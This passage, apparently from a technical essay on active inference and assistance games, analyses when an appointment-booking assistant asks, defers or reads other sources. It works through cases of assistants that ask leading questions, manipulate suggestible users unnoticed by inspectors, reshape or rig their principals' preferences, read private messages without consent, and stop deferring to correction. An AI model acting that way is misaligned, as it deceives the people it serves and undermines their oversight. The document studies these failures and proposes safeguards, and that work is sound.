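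The third difference is smaller in practice than in theory. Active inference allows an answer model in which the principal teaches, and Da Costa and colleagues propose agents that model other agents' minds, but the working systems don't include such a model. AIDA, for instance, records a contented wearer's silence as a missing value, although in an assistance game silence could be an answer. Many assistance games also simplify the principal. AssistanceZero trains with a fixed model of human behaviour that doesn't adapt to the assistant.

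The last difference affects what the machine does with the answer. The active inference assistant preferred pleased reactions, so it was indifferent to wrong bookings that it would never hear about. In an assistance game, the machine's reward depends on $\theta$ and not on what the machine observes, so a wrong booking lowers the reward whether or not anyone reacts. This gives the machine a reason to use what it learned without a separate rule.

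However, this link holds only inside the model, where the designer has written down the possible preferences and how they determine reward. Carey's machine with the sign error was also in an assistance game. People may also not know their own reward function yet, as in the bandit games Chan and colleagues studied. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more basic objection that if some human values can't be compared with each other, no single true reward function exists for the machine to learn. A machine that is unsure which reward function its principal has can still be certain, perhaps wrongly, that one exists.

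## When the agent learns from something other than asking

Epistemic value rewards information whatever its source. The appointment assistant can ask its principal whether the morning or the evening is better, but it could also:

- watch what the principal does, such as when they leave for work
- read records, such as past bookings and messages
- ask other people, such as the principal's partner
- consult a predictive model of the principal
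- book a slot and see how the principal reacts, which already competes with asking in a one-step score.

The curiosity that would lead the assistant to ask can therefore lead it to any of these instead.

### Information beyond what is already known

The assistant can compare the sources with the score used earlier for questions, counting only what each source would add to its present knowledge:

$$\text{score}(x) = I(s;o_x\,|\,d) - c_x$$

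Here $s$ is what the principal wants, $o_x$ is what the assistant would observe from source $x$, $d$ is everything it already knows, and $c_x$ is the penalty for using the source. As with questions, the assistant stops when no score is positive. *Value of Information* (2026), a framework for agents that talk to people, uses the same procedure but scores questions by the rise in expected reward.

The *chain rule* for information shows how much one source reduces the value of another. If $r$ is the content of the records and $o$ is the principal's answer, then

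$$I(s;r,o) = I(s;r) + I(s;o\,|\,r)$$

The total information from both sources is what the records provide plus what the answer adds once the assistant has read them. Suppose the records favour the right slot 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the principal's slips in answering. The records then provide 0.193 nats. An answer would provide 0.368 nats without the records, but it adds only 0.248 after them, because the two sources share 0.120 nats of information. The total is 0.441 nats whichever source comes first.

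| Reliability of the records | Information from the records | Value of asking afterwards | Score for asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 0 | 0.368 | 0.268 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 0.248 | 0.148 |
| 99% | 0.637 | 0.017 | −0.083 |

After reading records that are 99% reliable, the assistant has no reason to ask, because an answer would be worth less than the 0.1 penalty for asking. It stops asking once the records are about 94% reliable. Under Howard's rule, it should stop at 90%, because above that no single answer would change the booking.

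Records also make guessing more attractive. After reading the 80% records, the assistant has 0.500 nats of uncertainty left. A booking would resolve all of it, with only a 20% chance of being wrong. The assistant now books on a guess instead of asking whenever the penalty for a wrong booking is below 1.76, compared with 0.85 before. At a penalty of 1.5, it would ask without the records but guesses after reading them. It should still ask, because an answer would lower the expected loss by 0.15.

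### Sources that repeat or complete each other

These figures depend on the assistant knowing how its sources are related. Suppose the principal's calendar and the clinic's file both indicate the morning, and each is right 80% of the time. If the assistant treats them as independent, it becomes 94% sure of the morning. A question is then worth 0.092 nats, so it doesn't ask. But if the clinic copied its file from the calendar, the second record adds no information. The assistant should be only 80% sure, and a question is still worth 0.248 nats.

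Language models don't reliably discount repeated information. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026), models scored how worthwhile it would be to pursue various pieces of information, some of which closely resembled information they had already confirmed. When the researchers supplied the history and told the models to take it into account, one model's average score for these near-repeats fell from 0.82 to 0.26, but two other models' scores fell only from 0.87 to 0.63 and from 0.93 to 0.71. Supplying the history without the instruction did not reliably lower the scores.

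Two sources can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose the principal, who has switched slots about half the time, answers "not the same as last time". Neither this answer nor the last booking is informative alone, but together they provide the full 0.693 nats, so reading the records makes asking more valuable.

Old records lose value as preferences change. If a record was 99% reliable when the principal made it, but there is a 20% chance that their wishes have switched since, the assistant should be only 79% sure that it is still correct. Asking is then worth 0.253 nats, about as much as when the assistant has a fresh record that is 80% reliable.

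### Details that records don't contain

An agent can't learn everything a principal wants from records of the past. In *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, a user might ask the agent to book their usual restaurant for tomorrow. The agent can find the restaurant in past reservations, but it has to ask for the time and the number of guests. The test has 130 such tasks across 26 apps, a history of 3,051 events, and a simulated user who answers only what the agent asks. The researchers checked whether each missing detail could be found in the history or only by asking.

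Of the seven models tested, Claude Opus 5 did best. It carried out 92% of the required operations but completed only 48% of the tasks exactly as the user wanted. It asked for just 44% of the details that only the user could supply, and the other models asked for 11% to 26%. Even so, 23% to 40% of the models' requests were unnecessary, because the detail was in the history, didn't matter, or had already come up. Adding a separate stage for clarifying questions made the agents ask more and succeed more often, but it also increased the share of unnecessary questions.

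Ning and colleagues identify a problem that an active inference agent would share, although none of these models chose its questions by expected free energy and the test covers a single invented user. The agent can calculate what an answer would add only if its generative model includes the missing detail and correctly represents what the records can reveal about it. For example, an agent that treats last month's table for two as strong evidence of how many people will dine tomorrow will see little reason to ask.

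### Watching the principal

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns about people from screenshots and other data. It records what it infers as statements about the user, each with a confidence level and an estimate of how quickly it will go out of date. After seeing a wedding invitation, it might record with full confidence that the user is invited, and with a confidence of 0.4 that they need a suit.

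Eighteen people checked the statements that the system had inferred from their email. They judged about 76% of them accurate overall, and all of those with the highest confidence. Knowing which statements are reliable gives an agent more information and lets it save its questions for the doubtful ones. For example, if a source is right 76% of the time on a choice between two equally likely options, and every statement is equally doubtful, it provides an average of 0.142 nats of information per statement. If half the statements are certain, the other half are right 52% of the time, and the agent knows which are which, the average is 0.347 nats.

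In a second test, five people let an assistant based on the system watch their screens for five days, and two of them asked to keep it. Others might not want software to watch them. Epistemic value doesn't distinguish between reading someone's private messages and asking them a question. If the messages are 99% reliable and reading them carries no penalty, the appointment assistant reads them.

A designer can respond by penalizing the agent for using intrusive sources. With two slots, a penalty of 0.37 nats for reading the messages is just enough to make the assistant ask instead. With ten equally likely slots, and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the same penalty is too small. The messages provide 2.22 nats and an answer provides 1.76. After the penalties, reading the messages scores 1.85 and asking scores 1.66, so the assistant reads them. A penalty large enough to protect the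 principal's privacy in small decisions may therefore fail in larger ones, and the theory doesn't specify how large it should be.

### Asking other people

People know each other's wishes less well than they think, so someone close to the principal may be a poor substitute for the principal. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over who answered questions about their partner's end-of-life wishes. Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% matched their partner's own answer, while more than 80% felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well.

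Meier and colleagues also cite a review of studies in which people deciding for a patient were wrong about 32% of the time. They often assumed that the patient wanted what they would want. If the appointment assistant consulted a partner who was right 68% of the time, it would gain 0.066 nats. Asking the principal would then still gain it 0.326 nats, so the partner's opinion would only slightly reduce the need to ask.

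### How well models predict individuals

A sufficiently accurate predictive model could make many more questions redundant. One detailed test of such a model is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), since revised using newer models. In the study, 1,052 American adults each spoke to an AI interviewer for about two hours and completed surveys. A language model then used this material to predict each person's answers to other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later.

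| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Interview and surveys, with a model trained on other people's answers | 75.2% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best prediction came within about four percentage points of the person's own consistency. For attitudes like these, asking again may add little to a good simulation. But the simulation first needed two hours of interviews and a set of surveys, which is already a great deal of asking. With demographic details alone, the model did little better than always choosing the most common answer.

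The interviews and surveys also did not improve predictions of what people did in economic games with real money. The average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with demographic details, compared with 0.21 when people repeated the games. An assistant that spends its principal's money therefore has more reason to ask than one that predicts its principal's opinions.

Other results are less encouraging. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of individuals' responses to product prices. With a small language model, reorganising each person's survey record raised exact accuracy from 57% to 62% in one round of the survey and from 56% to 63% in another. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that simulated people differed on average from the real ones on seven of eight workplace preferences. The simulations mostly exaggerated how much people valued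 things such as sustainability and collaboration, and understated their interest in career development. Asking the same model again would not correct such systematic errors.

A model can also have a low average error without having learned anything about the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from their writing. In many cases the predictions stayed close to what the model would guess for anyone. If the appointment assistant already knows that 60% of people prefer the morning, a model that predicts the same 60% for this user adds no information, and asking the user is as useful as it was before.

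### Predictions in place of an answer

Medical ethicists have studied cases where nobody can ask the principal. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether someone would want resuscitation. Its models were right up to 70.6% of the time, better than the people's partners. But 63.3% of Meier and colleagues' sample, drawn from the same survey programme, wanted resuscitation, so always guessing "yes" would be right nearly as often.

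In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a more ambitious proposal to train a language model on a patient's own writing and records. They argue that when a patient can't speak and has left no instructions, doctors need the best available estimate of what the patient would want, and that it is fair to compare the model's predictions with those of relatives, who are often wrong.

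Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the patient's records show what they wanted, doctors should read the records, and if they don't, the model can only use what similar people want. The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, supports the first half of this objection. A prediction calculated from the records can't contain more information about the patient than the records and general knowledge about people do together. It may contain less, because training can lose the date of a remark or the fact that it was a joke. Marchegiani therefore suggests software that finds the patient's relevant statements and presents them word for word.

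The inequality applies to an ideal reader, though. Nobody can read ten years of messages in an emergency, so a model may still help by interpreting evidence that people would miss. The second half of the objection also depends on what the prediction is for. What similar people want is evidence of what the patient wants, so it can make the prediction more accurate, but Marchegiani objects that a decision based on it doesn't rest on the patient's own values.

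Both sides cite a figure of about 85% accuracy from an earlier version of Park and colleagues' work. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that such figures are the model's accuracy divided by how consistent the person's own answers were after two weeks, so 85% doesn't mean that the model matched 85% of people's answers.

Earp and colleagues also report a suggestion that combines prediction with asking. While a person can still make their own decisions, a model would draft their instructions for future care, and the person would correct and approve them. The draft would reduce the effort of answering while leaving the final decision to the person.

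### Permission is not a fact to predict

That final say matters most when the agent needs permission to do something. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that its principal would let it read their messages. Even a perfectly reliable answer would provide only 0.056 nats of information, less than the penalty for asking. The assistant would therefore not ask, even though correctly predicting that someone would agree is not the same as having their agreement. The more confident it became, the less reason it would have to ask.

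Users of Shaikh and colleagues' system consent to each stream of data it can observe. A separate filter then removes what it predicts the user would not expect the system to record. The filter may prevent some harm, but it relies on the system's own model of the user, so an error in that model could also cause the filter to let something private through.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) presents a theoretical framework that keeps permission separate from the agent's beliefs. A personal assistant acts under a mandate that its principal grants and can revoke, and the mandate also covers what the assistant may observe. Within those limits, the assistant chooses whether to act, ask, keep watching, wait or do nothing. For the appointment assistant, this would mean removing the messages from its available sources until the principal agrees. An expected free energy score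 ranks only the available actions, so the designer has to provide this restriction separately.

### The off-switch paper's caveat

Other sources of information affect whether a machine accepts correction as well as whether it asks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note at the end of the off-switch paper that, in their model, the principal's decision is the only evidence about what is worth doing. If there were other sources, the machine might have reason to avoid correction until it had learned more, and then decide for itself.

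For a single decision, no other source can improve on deferring to a principal who never makes a mistake if deferring has no drawback, because deferring already leads to the best outcome in every case. Another source can be better when the principal is fallible. In the earlier example of an action with a 60% chance of being good, deferring to a principal who is right 90% of the time is worth 0.5. If the machine could consult a source that was right 95% of the time, deciding for itself would be worth 0.55.

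The essay *updated deference* argues more broadly that a machine that acts over a long period and is unsure of its goal would have no reason to defer once it had learned all it could about that goal by observing people. If it could foresee this, it might judge even before then that it would do better by staying in control. This is harmful if its way of learning leads to the wrong goal, as in Carey's examples.

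The essay also considers making the machine believe that it can't learn the goal from people's behaviour. This would remove its reason to defer. The machine defers only because it believes that people's decisions reflect the right goal, and if they do, it can learn the goal from them.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, accepts that a machine uncertain about its goal may prefer to defer, but only if, as the off-switch research assumes, its uncertainty matches the evidence and the people it defers to decide well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' caveat suggests that the machine's other sources of information matter too. A designer therefore can't tell from a machine's uncertainty alone whether it will defer.

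### Asking without deferring

An agent asks when it seeks an answer as evidence, and defers when it lets the principal's decision stand regardless of its own beliefs. The two are easy to confuse because the machine in the off-switch game does both in a single move.

A machine that is confident enough may go ahead even after its principal says "stop", as in the earlier off-switch example. It can still choose to ask, because the answer has epistemic value. After the machine has consulted the source that is right 95% of the time, its principal's opinion provides another 0.079 nats of information on average, although it never changes what the machine does.

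In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) uses a hotel booking to distinguish learning from deferring. An assistant called Rob thinks that booking an expensive hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Proposing the booking and obeying her reply is worth 40.5 on average, because she would refuse in the 10% of cases where she dislikes it. Neth then supposes that Rob might misunderstand her, for instance because of a noisy connection.

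If Rob mishears "yes" as "no", or "no" as "yes", with probability $e$, then obeying what he hears is worth $40.5 - 41e$. This falls below 40, the value of booking whatever the reply, when $e$ exceeds about 1.2%. With a 2% chance of mishearing, Rob does better to book even after hearing "no", although the reply is still evidence that Alice dislikes the hotel. A small chance of mishearing is therefore enough to make a confident assistant stop deferring. If Rob is less sure to begin with, and thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60, he should obey as long as the chance of mishearing is below about 31%.

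Neth also argues that some machines may not value learning. An agent that gives special weight to the worst outcome may avoid evidence that could mislead it, and an agent that doubts whether it will update its beliefs correctly may reject even free information. This objection is weaker against active inference, which rewards information directly. But rewarding an agent for learning doesn't make it obey, so the objection about misheard replies still applies fully.

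A machine can also defer without trying to learn what anyone wants. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), a machine chooses between acting alone and a move called "ask", which hands the decision to a person. When the paper reproduces the off-switch game in this framework, the machine's reason to defer comes from its learned rewards, not from uncertainty about the person's preferences.

A designer can require the agent to get approval whatever it believes. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five separate goals, with deference ranked first and the task last. Waiting for the person's decision scores 1 on the deference goal, while acting or switching off without waiting scores −1. Deference is weighted so heavily that no gain on the other goals can outweigh it. Nayebi proves that in a one-round version of the off-switch game, the best policy is always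 to wait, even if the person makes mistakes and the agent has better information. If the agent learns these goals imperfectly, the chance of a violation rises at most in proportion to the errors.

The appointment assistant would need a similar addition to its score. A booking can provide at most 0.693 nats of information, and asking for approval carries a penalty of 0.1. A penalty of 0.8 for booking without approval would therefore make asking score higher than booking without approval, whatever the assistant believes. But an assistant that is almost certain and plans only one step ahead would then do nothing, because asking would provide too little information to outweigh its penalty. It would ask only if it planned far enough ahead to count the approved booking that would follow, and if leaving the appointment unbooked lowered its score.

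Nayebi proves that a machine that always waits for permission can still do harm on average if the person allows harmful actions. To guarantee that people benefit, we must also assume that they stop the machine whenever they expect its action to be worse than switching it off, and that switching it off is not itself harmful on average.

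## When the agent shapes the answers

Making an agent wait for approval protects the principal only if the approval is the principal's own. In most of the examples so far, an answer depended on what the principal wanted and on random slips. But the agent chooses how and when to ask, and it may have been talking to the principal for weeks, so it can influence the answers. Its score can give it reasons to do so. It may prefer some answers to others, and it may score better with people who are easy to predict or please.

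### Answers the agent would like to hear

Suppose the appointment assistant thinks the morning and the evening equally likely, and asks "Is the morning best for you?" Its prior preferences favour the reply "yes" over "no" by $g$ nats. If it asks neutrally, it expects to hear "no" half the time. It could instead ask "The morning suits you, like everyone else, doesn't it?" Suppose this leading question gets "yes" 95% of the time whatever the principal wants, so the reply carries no information. The two questions score

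$$\text{Neutral: } 0.368 - \frac{g}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{Leading: } -0.05g$$

The penalty for asking applies to both, so it cancels. The agent favors the leading question once $g$ exceeds 0.82, where the preferences make "yes" about 2.3 times as probable as "no". That is a mild preference compared with FrozenLake, where the agent's best and worst outcomes were 8 nats apart.

A designer could create such a preference by accident. The assistant already prefers pleased reactions to annoyed ones by $c$ nats. If it asks "Are you happy with this booking?", then "yes" is a pleased reaction and $g$ equals $c$. At even odds and $c = 2$, the neutral question scores −0.63 and the leading one −0.10. The hearing-aid agent AIDA has a similar preference for positive appraisals, but it can't ask leading questions because it doesn't communicate in words.

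The assistant might also stop asking. If it likes silence as much as "yes", it asks the neutral question only while $g$ is below 0.54 and never asks the leading one. If it dislikes silence as much as "no", it keeps asking, and switches to the leading question when $g$ passes 0.82.

In this example the assistant at least knows that the "yes" is not evidence, so it stays at even odds. If it modeled the answer as though the loaded wording were neutral, it would become falsely certain, as it did with the principal who said "morning" out of politeness.

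In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems of humans and AIs, describes another way for preferences to distort answers. If brains encode goals as predictions, he expects people to do some wishful thinking by default. Someone hoping to meet a friend may mistake a stranger's face for the friend's. Similarly, an agent that mixed its goals with its forecasts might interpret a mumble as the "yes" it wanted. In the standard formulas, prior preferences don't cause this bias because they affect only the choice of action.

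Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get their approval. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, so an inspector who sampled a few conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

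If the appointment assistant could tell who was suggestible, it would likewise ask suggestible people the leading question and stubborn people the neutral one. Suppose the leading question gets "yes" from a stubborn principal only 60% of the time, again regardless of what they want. At $g = 2$, the leading question scores −0.80 with that principal, worse than the neutral question's −0.63.

### People who are easy to predict

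Setting all preferences over answers to zero removes the assistant's reason to seek a "yes", but the assistant still gains when answers are less ambiguous. This often benefits the person it asks too. If clearer wording raises the reliability of answers from 90% to 98%, ambiguity falls from 0.325 to 0.098 nats and the question provides 0.595 nats of information instead of 0.368.

The assistant can also reduce ambiguity by changing the person. Suppose the principal has no preference between two appointment slots and answers at random, so each answer has an ambiguity of 0.693 nats. If the assistant presses them to make up their mind, their answers become 90% reliable. The assistant can't predict which slot they will choose, so it still gives each reply a 50% chance and the risk term doesn't change, but ambiguity falls by 0.368 nats. The assistant can now learn a preference by asking, but it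 created that preference by pressing the principal, who didn't need one.

The pressure is stronger in Da Costa and colleagues' version of the score, which counts observations only through their ambiguity. A principal who says "fine" to everything has an ambiguity of zero, which scores better than the 0.325 of a principal who gives mostly accurate answers.

Murray-Smith and colleagues count something similar as an advantage. They expect two active inference agents, such as a user and an interface, to bring each other into a "mutually predictable region", which spares the interface from having to model unusual behaviour. They also describe agents that work to simplify their surroundings to make them easier to predict and control. This is harmless when the surroundings are documents on a desktop, but when they include the user, it could suppress unusual behaviour that the user wanted. Kulveit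 says in his interview with Filan that, without added preferences, an active inference system would explore a little and then try to make its environment more predictable.

Recommender systems, which choose what people see online, raise the same worry. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) repeats an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a recommender can predict its users better by making them more predictable. It adds that when a recommender improves, its designers may not be able to tell whether it has learned about its users, the users have changed on their own, or it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. Recording the system's forecasts before each answer, the safeguard that Gautheron and colleagues recommend, wouldn't distinguish these cases, because the forecasts would improve in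 all three.

### Can curiosity reward rewriting someone's preferences?

When epistemic value is measured by mutual information, as it has been so far, an agent learns nothing by changing someone's preferences to a result it already knows. The information term therefore gives it no reason to try. If the assistant is certain that it can make the principal want the morning, hearing "morning" afterwards provides zero nats of information.

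But some published scores don't use mutual information. PUMA, the counselling system, has a formula whose information term is only the uncertainty expected to remain about the client's next state. Luo and colleagues begin their derivation with the full expression,

$$I(s';o\,|\,a) = \underbrace{H[Q(s'|a)]}_{\text{uncertainty before the reply}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H[Q(s'|o,a)]\big]}_{\text{uncertainty after the reply}}$$

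where $s'$ is the client's next state. They then drop the first term, on the grounds that it hardly varies between the moves available. That is reasonable if every move leaves the client's state much as it was. It is harder to accept for a system designed to predict how its moves will change the client. The dropped term is what would stop the agent from getting credit for making the client's state predictable.

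Suppose the appointment assistant is 80% sure that the principal wants the morning slot. Besides waiting or asking, it can try to persuade the principal to want the morning and not listen to any reply. There is then a 95% chance that the principal wants the morning. Or it can raise so many doubts that the principal forgets their old preference and is equally likely to want either slot, and then ask. As before, answers are 90% reliable.

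| Action | Uncertainty remaining | Information about the new preference | Information about the original preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.252 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| Persuade | 0.199 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsettle, then ask | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0 |

An assistant that minimises remaining uncertainty persuades the principal. If the persuasion were slightly less effective, leaving a 93% chance that the principal wants the morning, persuading would score about as well as asking.

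An assistant that maximises mutual information about the new preference does the opposite. It unsettles the principal, because a person in doubt gives more informative answers. The defence covers only changes with a known result, so it misses this case. As in the earlier example where a question became more valuable after a month, the change makes asking more informative, but here the assistant causes the change. The assistant has reason to simply ask only if it maximises information about the original preference.

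PUMA's results can't show whether the formula pushes clients into predictable states, because the selection step, as printed, doesn't calculate the formula. Agents trained on a related objective do show this tendency. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained agents only to minimise the entropy of the states they visit. The agents learned to gather information about moving objects and to control them, since a controlled object is easier to predict. Such an objective doesn't distinguish between people and objects.

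The defence also leaves out the pragmatic term. Suppose the assistant knows that the principal wants an evening slot. Evening slots are available only half the time, while morning slots are always free. If a wrong booking carries a penalty of 2, respecting the principal's preference has an expected penalty of 1. Talking the principal into the morning works 95% of the time and carries a penalty of 0.1, for a total expected penalty of 0.15. Even with nothing left to learn, an assistant that plans two steps ahead and judges plans only by the principal's satisfaction at the end will talk them into the morning.

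### Do real systems change what people want?

The 95% success rate is invented. The evidence from real people shows smaller, less deliberate effects from chatbots that don't minimise expected free energy.

In two of the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They chose immediately after the conversation, so these experiments can't show whether the change lasts. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a study of 12 sessions over three weeks, which found that people's experience of dealing with other people gets worse over time when they use a sycophantic AI, meaning one that flatters them or agrees too readily.

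*Tailored to you* (2026) found that people who used a chatbot repeatedly felt closer to it with each session, thought it more competent and useful, and volunteered more information about themselves, whichever version they used. The study can't establish whether the closeness caused the disclosure. If it does, an agent that plans ahead has a reason to cultivate closeness. Suppose a principal who trusts the assistant gives answers that are 95% reliable instead of 80%. At even odds, each answer then provides 0.495 nats of information instead of 0.193, whether or not the closeness is good for the principal.

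Even a neutral question can change a preference. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research on how people form preferences while answering. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Their stated preferences also depend on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After choosing, people tend to like the chosen option more than before, especially if their original preference was weak.

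This last effect is a problem for an agent that asks. A principal who has no preference may say "morning" at random and then come to prefer it. If the assistant asks again, the principal will confirm a preference that the first question created.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while already acting on it. Such an agent tries to do well on whatever reward function it ends up with, so it may try to learn one that is easy to satisfy.

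Their main example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the first answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. The effect of the child's choice of parent depends on what each parent would say.

- If both parents would give the same answer, the learning is *uninfluenceable*. The right career is a fact about the world, and asking either parent reveals it.
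- If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child knows this, the learning is *riggable*. The child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the learning is *unriggable* but still influenceable. Neither choice makes "banker" more likely on average. But when the parents would disagree, the child's career depends on whom they happened to ask.

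Formally, let $h$ be everything the agent has done and seen, and $\mu$ the environment it is in. Learning is uninfluenceable if the probability of each reward function $R$ can be written as

$$P(R|h) = \sum_\mu P(R|\mu)\,P(\mu|h)$$

In an uninfluenceable learning process, the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in. Unriggable learning requires only that the agent can't change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might learn. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse: if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average.

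An agent with a riggable process may accept a sure loss. Suppose the child knows the parents disagree, and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whatever the career. The child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 available as a doctor, even though asking her is worse by the standards of either career. An agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, but it can still do something perverse. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. If it can swap the goals before the toss, it does, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. The process is still unriggable, since each goal keeps a probability of one half.

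Another experiment trained agents on a small grid with a mother, a father, some money and a stethoscope. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and the mother's answer counted as the correct one. The table gives each agent's reward by that standard.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
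| Both "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, even odds | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, even odds | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent asks a question whose answer it already knows, because "banker" becomes its goal only when it hears the answer. In the second row, it refuses to ask because the answer would give it a harder goal. An observer who took questions as a sign of concern for the principal would misread the agent in both cases.

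The counterfactual agent in the last column uses the remedy that Armstrong and colleagues propose, which they explain with an agent told to pursue the goal written on a note in an envelope. If the note was written an hour ago, the agent can't influence the goal. If it will be written in an hour, the agent can write it itself. But if the agent must pursue the goal that people would have written had they never switched it on, it again can't influence the goal, because writing the note itself would give it no information about what they would have written. In the grid, the agent pursues whatever the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her.

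This method can make any learning process uninfluenceable, but the agent has to work out what would have happened, and the designer has to define precisely what counts as "asking" or a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, which is a serious drawback for designers who expect to correct their mistakes later.

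The appointment assistant's learning is uninfluenceable if the principal's preference is a fixed hidden fact and the answer model is correct. It can become riggable if the principal's answers set the assistant's prior preferences, or if the assistant's goal is to satisfy whatever the principal wants at the end.

### Whose preferences count when people change

People also change their minds for good reasons, and an agent can help them do so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order fast food. The assistant can't satisfy both requests. The paper models such cases as a decision process in which the person's preferences can change over time and the agent's actions can affect them.

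In another example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He values the first one at −100, but seeing it changes his preferences so that he values each later one at 100. If the system scores each step by the preferences he holds at that moment, its total is positive from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues compare this method with seven others and find a drawback to each.

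| Notion of alignment | Preferences that count | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those held at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those held at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to being influenced |
| Initial | Those held at the start | Can lock people in or leave them unhappy |
| Natural shifts | Those they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve their preferences, and can still allow harmful influence |
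| Constrained real-time | Those held at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the system | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic | Those held now, looking one step ahead | Less capable, and still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | All the preferences a person could come to have, none of which may judge the system worse than doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

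The initial notion can fail when someone wants something that won't make him happy. Suppose Derek wants to be a poet but will hate it if he becomes one. A system that follows his initial preferences will keep encouraging him anyway. The final notion resembles the usual training of chatbots on human ratings, in which people judge a reply after reading it. A reply can therefore earn a better rating by flattering them or hiding something.

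Their examples also complicate the advice to make an agent plan further ahead. Planning two steps ahead improved the appointment assistant's questions, but a longer plan also gives an agent more time to benefit from influencing the user. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases with two possible sets of preferences and a change that can't be undone. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, an agent that optimizes for real-time preferences and plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Shortening the plan doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence, since clickbait brings reward immediately and loses the user's trust only later.

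They conclude that no purely formal test will identify the right notion. The same numbers can describe both Bob's conversion and an influence that most people would welcome, with only the story around the numbers differing.

### Limiting the agent's influence

The designer of an agent that books appointments can avoid much of this difficulty. The simplest step is to give the agent no preference about what the principal says, which sets $g$ to zero. At even odds, the neutral question then beats the leading one by 0.368 nats. The agent still needs a reason to book the right slot. A preference for pleased reactions would bring the problem back, for example by rewarding the agent for making it hard to complain. The penalty therefore has to depend on whether the booking was right, as with unseen reactions.

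The designer can also define "right" by what the principal wanted before the conversation began. If $s_0$ is that earlier preference and $k_a$ is the penalty for using action $a$, the score becomes

$$\text{score}(a) = I(s_0;o\,|\,a) - c\,P(\text{booking wrong for } s_0\,|\,a) - k_a$$

The assistant can't change $s_0$, because it is in the past. Persuading the principal reveals nothing about $s_0$, and unsettling them destroys the evidence. In the example with scarce evening slots, talking the principal into the morning no longer helps, since a morning booking still carries the full penalty of 2. Clearer wording still improves the score. But the answer model has to allow for the chance that an answer reflects the conversation more than the original preference, or the assistant will mistake its own influence for evidence.

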